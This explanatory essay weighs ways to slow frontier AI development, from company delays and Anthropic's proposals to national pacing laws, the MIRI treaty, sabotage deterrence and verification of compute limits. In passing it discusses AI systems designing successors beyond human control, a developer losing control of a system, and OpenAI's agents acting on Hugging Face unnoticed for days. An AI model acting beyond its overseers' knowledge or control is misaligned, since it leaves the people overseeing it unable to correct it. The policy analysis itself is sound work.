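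In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued for what he calls capability restraint, because making AI safe takes time and in some realistic futures researchers will not have enough of it unless developers slow down. He says that people who accept this but reject all restraint are in effect saying that in those futures "our plan is to die". This is a strong argument for making a slowdown possible. Whether to slow down, and how, depends on the downsides of each kind of slowdown and how long it would last.

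### Slowing down alone

A developer that is ahead can use the time its lead gives it for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." If it is not far enough ahead, it can drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research that everyone can use. A cautious company can do either without its rivals' cooperation, so it can start whenever it likes.

Anthropic has begun to give up a little of its lead by delaying pretraining for six weeks, which postpones work on its next model as well as the model's release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in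 *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help build better ones. If it finished such a model every three months, it would do without the newest model's help about 15% of the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the same rate, that would be 66% to 99% of the time. Anthropic would still have help from older models, so even the longer wait would not stop research.

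Slowing down alone helps only while a country is ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. After that, the country's safety would depend on what its rival did. A developer that drops out altogether removes its own share of the danger and gives its rivals less to copy, but the danger from other developers remains.

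### Promising to stop if others do

A company can promise to stop once its main rivals have promised the same. The promise barely restricts the company until they accept, and a company that hurries only because it fears the others has good reason to make it. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly. The country has a reason to rush if its rival is going to, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. He warns that in such a situation, assuming that a rival will rush can lead it to do so.

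In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. Its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* said the proposal was short on specifics. Anthropic said the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, and offered arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

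Anthropic could propose an agreement that names the companies that would have to join, the work they would all stop, and the people who would check compliance. Rivals could then accept or refuse in public. If Anthropic says only that it wants coordination, rivals have nothing specific to accept or refuse, so its statement is poor evidence of what any company would do.

Even a precise promise to pause can fail. If every rival has to sign, one refusal cancels it, but if some are left out, they can use the pause to catch up. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A promise also won't influence a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, since it would rather have everyone race than everyone stop.

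### Pacing within one country

A national law can bind all the companies in a country at once, so none of them has to trust the others. The employees' letter of July 2026 was a modest step towards government involvement. Its more than 1,300 signatories, from rival companies, asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for pacing AI. They worried most about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies want the means to slow AI development, but not that they want to slow it now. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

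Amodei went further in September. His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get ongoing access much like an employee's, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents | Each company; Anthropic committed itself immediately |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Companies, with help from their governments |
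| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify it | Governments |

Only the first step bound Anthropic, and it contains no speed limit. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is keeping to a limit, but someone has to set one. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. It would also require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

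Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about national regulation. A company would send its evidence of safety to a neutral agency and wait for approval before taking a dangerous step. The agency would not need to build any AI, just as aviation regulators do not build aircraft. The companies could keep their secrets and go on competing. Governments already forbid some dangerous research, such as work on biological weapons, and he thinks a serious effort at enforcement would deter most illegal AI projects.

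Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf is right about the voluntary version, since a company could ignore an evaluator it had invited in. His objection is much weaker against a law with penalties, which Amodei has since asked for.

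A country can pass a law to slow its own AI development with little cooperation from foreign rivals at first. If they are a year behind, it can slow down for some time before they catch up. After that, it has to persuade them to slow down too, find another way to hold them back, or give up its own limits.

### An international moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 100,000 people have signed, including Hinton. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The second condition addresses the objection that nobody has asked the public to accept the risk. The one-sentence statement leaves open who would enforce the ban or judge whether the conditions had been met.

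Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that fills in those details. The United States and China would form an executive council and bring in other countries over time. People could keep using existing AI, but the treaty would limit how many basic calculations (FLOP) a new training run could use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

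| Size of training run | Rule in the treaty | Time needed on 16 H100s at half their top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to two weeks |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than four years |

The last column, which assumes ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, shows why the treaty needs both limits. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take years to complete a banned run. But 1,600 hidden chips, worth about $50 million, could do it in two weeks, so the treaty works only if inspectors can find clusters of that size.

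The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. They could punish dangerous projects with sanctions or, if necessary, disrupt them. The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a several-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse.

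A treaty requires far more from a rival than the milder measures do. China and the United States would both have to admit foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for this yet. They chose the two countries as leaders because most frontier development happens there, but they think a pact between those two alone would hold for only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

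Carlsmith sees another difficulty in letting development resume. Suppose the United States wants to build a new model and has to convince an international agency that the model is safe. The evidence may reveal the model's most valuable secrets, and some of the agency's staff may be Chinese or working for China. The United States might withhold the evidence, or share it and find that a secret Chinese project had learned from it. A national regulator has less of this problem because it and the companies are subject to the same government. A treaty that stopped development without letting it resume would avoid the problem, but would give safety researchers no way to use their results.

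### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can count chips because very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Once inspectors have found the chips, they can try to determine whether the owner is training a new model or only running an old one. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, and later relying on tamper-resistant devices built into the chips.

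Ideas are much harder to count. A better algorithm, meaning here a better way to train or run a model, can achieve the same result with fewer calculations. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If a leader stops and a secret project keeps improving its algorithms at one of these rates, it will draw level after the following time:

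| Secret project's computing power, compared with the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

The same arithmetic applies to the treaty's limits. After 4.4 years at the middle rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a moratorium, because researchers need many chips to test their ideas, but AI that does research could speed it up again.

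Scher and colleagues hope to enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, rewarding whistleblowers and using ordinary espionage. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That was a reasonable basis for a plan in 2025, but AI agents now do a growing share of the research, and they can do it on chips that the treaty would allow for running existing models. Inspectors would therefore need to know what those agents were working on, which is much more intrusive to check than the size of a training run.

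Carlsmith cites the treaty banning biological weapons as a warning. It had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union signed it but ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Governments might need surveillance that was itself frightening to be sure that nobody anywhere was improving algorithms. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could control chips well enough to be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending system for at least a few years. He is much more doubtful about a pause lasting decades.

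Delaying a rival by a few years could be enough to change the argument for racing. To justify an agreement that delays its rival by three years, a state needs to show only that safety researchers would use the time well and that its own position would be no worse afterwards, even if the rival might still build superintelligence later.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that does not require trust. They argued that a state will stop a rival from gaining total dominance through AI if it can. The state could steal information, corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. If each state expects the other to do this, neither gains by attempting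 to dominate. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and thought it already existed in a rough form.

They also suggested that, to make it more stable, states should make clear how they would escalate and which projects would provoke an attack, and should build their data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They said inspections could reassure a rival that a project was harmless.

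Threatening to sabotage a rival's project works only if the project is visible and open to attack, and if the rival believes the threat. Suppose a project takes a year, and foreign spies have a 30% chance each quarter of finding and wrecking it. The project then has only a 24% chance of finishing. If the spies' chance is 10% a quarter, the project's chance of finishing rises to 66%, and an ambitious government might well try. The last and most dangerous stage could also be the quickest. OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less about a project than the company running it.

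Carlsmith's first impression is that the arrangement would be dangerously unstable, partly because states would try to defend their projects against sabotage. A country that is attacked may also have copies of the model elsewhere and be able to start again within weeks. And a government could mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid to dominate, and bomb a nuclear-armed country. These are strong objections to relying on sabotage alone, but the threat might be more useful in support of a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that members could deliberately build their approved data centres where the others could destroy them, so that the others could stop a country that expelled its inspectors.

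Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does little to prevent accidents. It deters a state that wants to dominate its rivals, but a company could lose control of a system that no foreign government had thought worth attacking.

### What restraint would cost

If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means more people die. Bostrom put the yearly death rate without it at 2.5%, but Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, or about 60 million deaths a year. Carlsmith's figure seems better for a short delay because it is the share of people who actually die in a year. He also allows for a 0.1% yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys humanity's future.

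A further year of delay is then worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.75 percentage points. For humanity's long-term future, a reduction of about 0.1 points is enough. If the risk is 10% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, people now alive should want to wait three or four years, while someone concerned only with the long-term future should want to wait more than 20. Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worth it if governments could start and stop it sensibly. But he criticises advocates who would keep a ban until there is proof of safety or near-universal agreement, because other dangers continue during the delay. This criticism may apply to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which requires scientific consensus, depending on how broad that consensus has to be.

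Carlsmith worries most that restraint will concentrate power. Governments might merge all advanced AI work into one international project, or one country might gain enough military superiority to force the others to stop. Whoever controlled the project or the army could abuse that power. A national regulator that only approves or rejects other people's models poses less of this danger. Racing also concentrates power, and more deliberately, so the danger is a reason to avoid some forms of restraint but not a reason to race.

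He still supports serious work on restraint, but disagrees with those who want safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. If a pause is likely to last a few years at most, people have to use it to learn how to make AI safe.

### Whether a slowdown would help China or the largest companies

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead, and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power that they should not waste. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that democracies could lose their lead through restraint. A treaty that kept every country at its current level would avoid this in principle, but he thinks that in practice many agreements could give China time to catch up or access to American secrets.

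Amodei proposes slowing down at home while restricting China's access to chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But chip restrictions may conflict with efforts to reach a treaty, because a government that is trying to deny China chips will find it harder to win China's trust. China could reasonably ask why it should accept a limit designed to keep it behind.

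Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models would not automatically bring military domination, since factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it. This is a good reply to people who treat any loss of the lead as a disaster, but it is less convincing about a large lead in systems that can do most military and scientific work.

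Other critics suspect the companies of wanting protection from competitors. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found it "pretty convenient" for a company to propose a pause when it has billions of dollars coming in and would keep earning them. A total freeze would keep the leading companies ahead, but a speed limit at the frontier would slow only the leaders and let everyone else catch up. Complicated paperwork is more likely to protect large companies, since they can afford the lawyers, but a law can avoid much of this effect by exempting small developers.

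The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July defending these models, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not see them fail. That is true, but a company can correct or withdraw a closed model, and it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A law that limited the pace of AI development but let companies publish the weights of their most dangerous models would therefore be hard to enforce. The law could exempt most open-weight models, which are well behind the frontier.

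### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. Their support makes it harder for any of the three companies to claim that its American rivals would never agree to slow down. But approving of the plan does not commit them to carrying it out, and they gave up nothing by doing so.

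President Trump has been less receptive. In May he cancelled the signing of an order on government review of advanced models, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He later signed a revised version, which Fortune (2026) describes as a voluntary collaboration with the companies. The White House Accord, which includes controls, audits and oversight by company boards, is also voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Even a binding framework would not amount to pacing, because it would not limit how fast companies develop AI.

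Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much stricter bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

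The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Existing models already exceed most people at many tasks, so courts would need a more exact test. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to pass a law on AI. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

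Talks with China have produced less. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, and Amodei welcomed them. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit either country's AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Both governments could begin that work without slowing any project. Until they have seriously tried it, neither can say that its only choices are to race or to give way.
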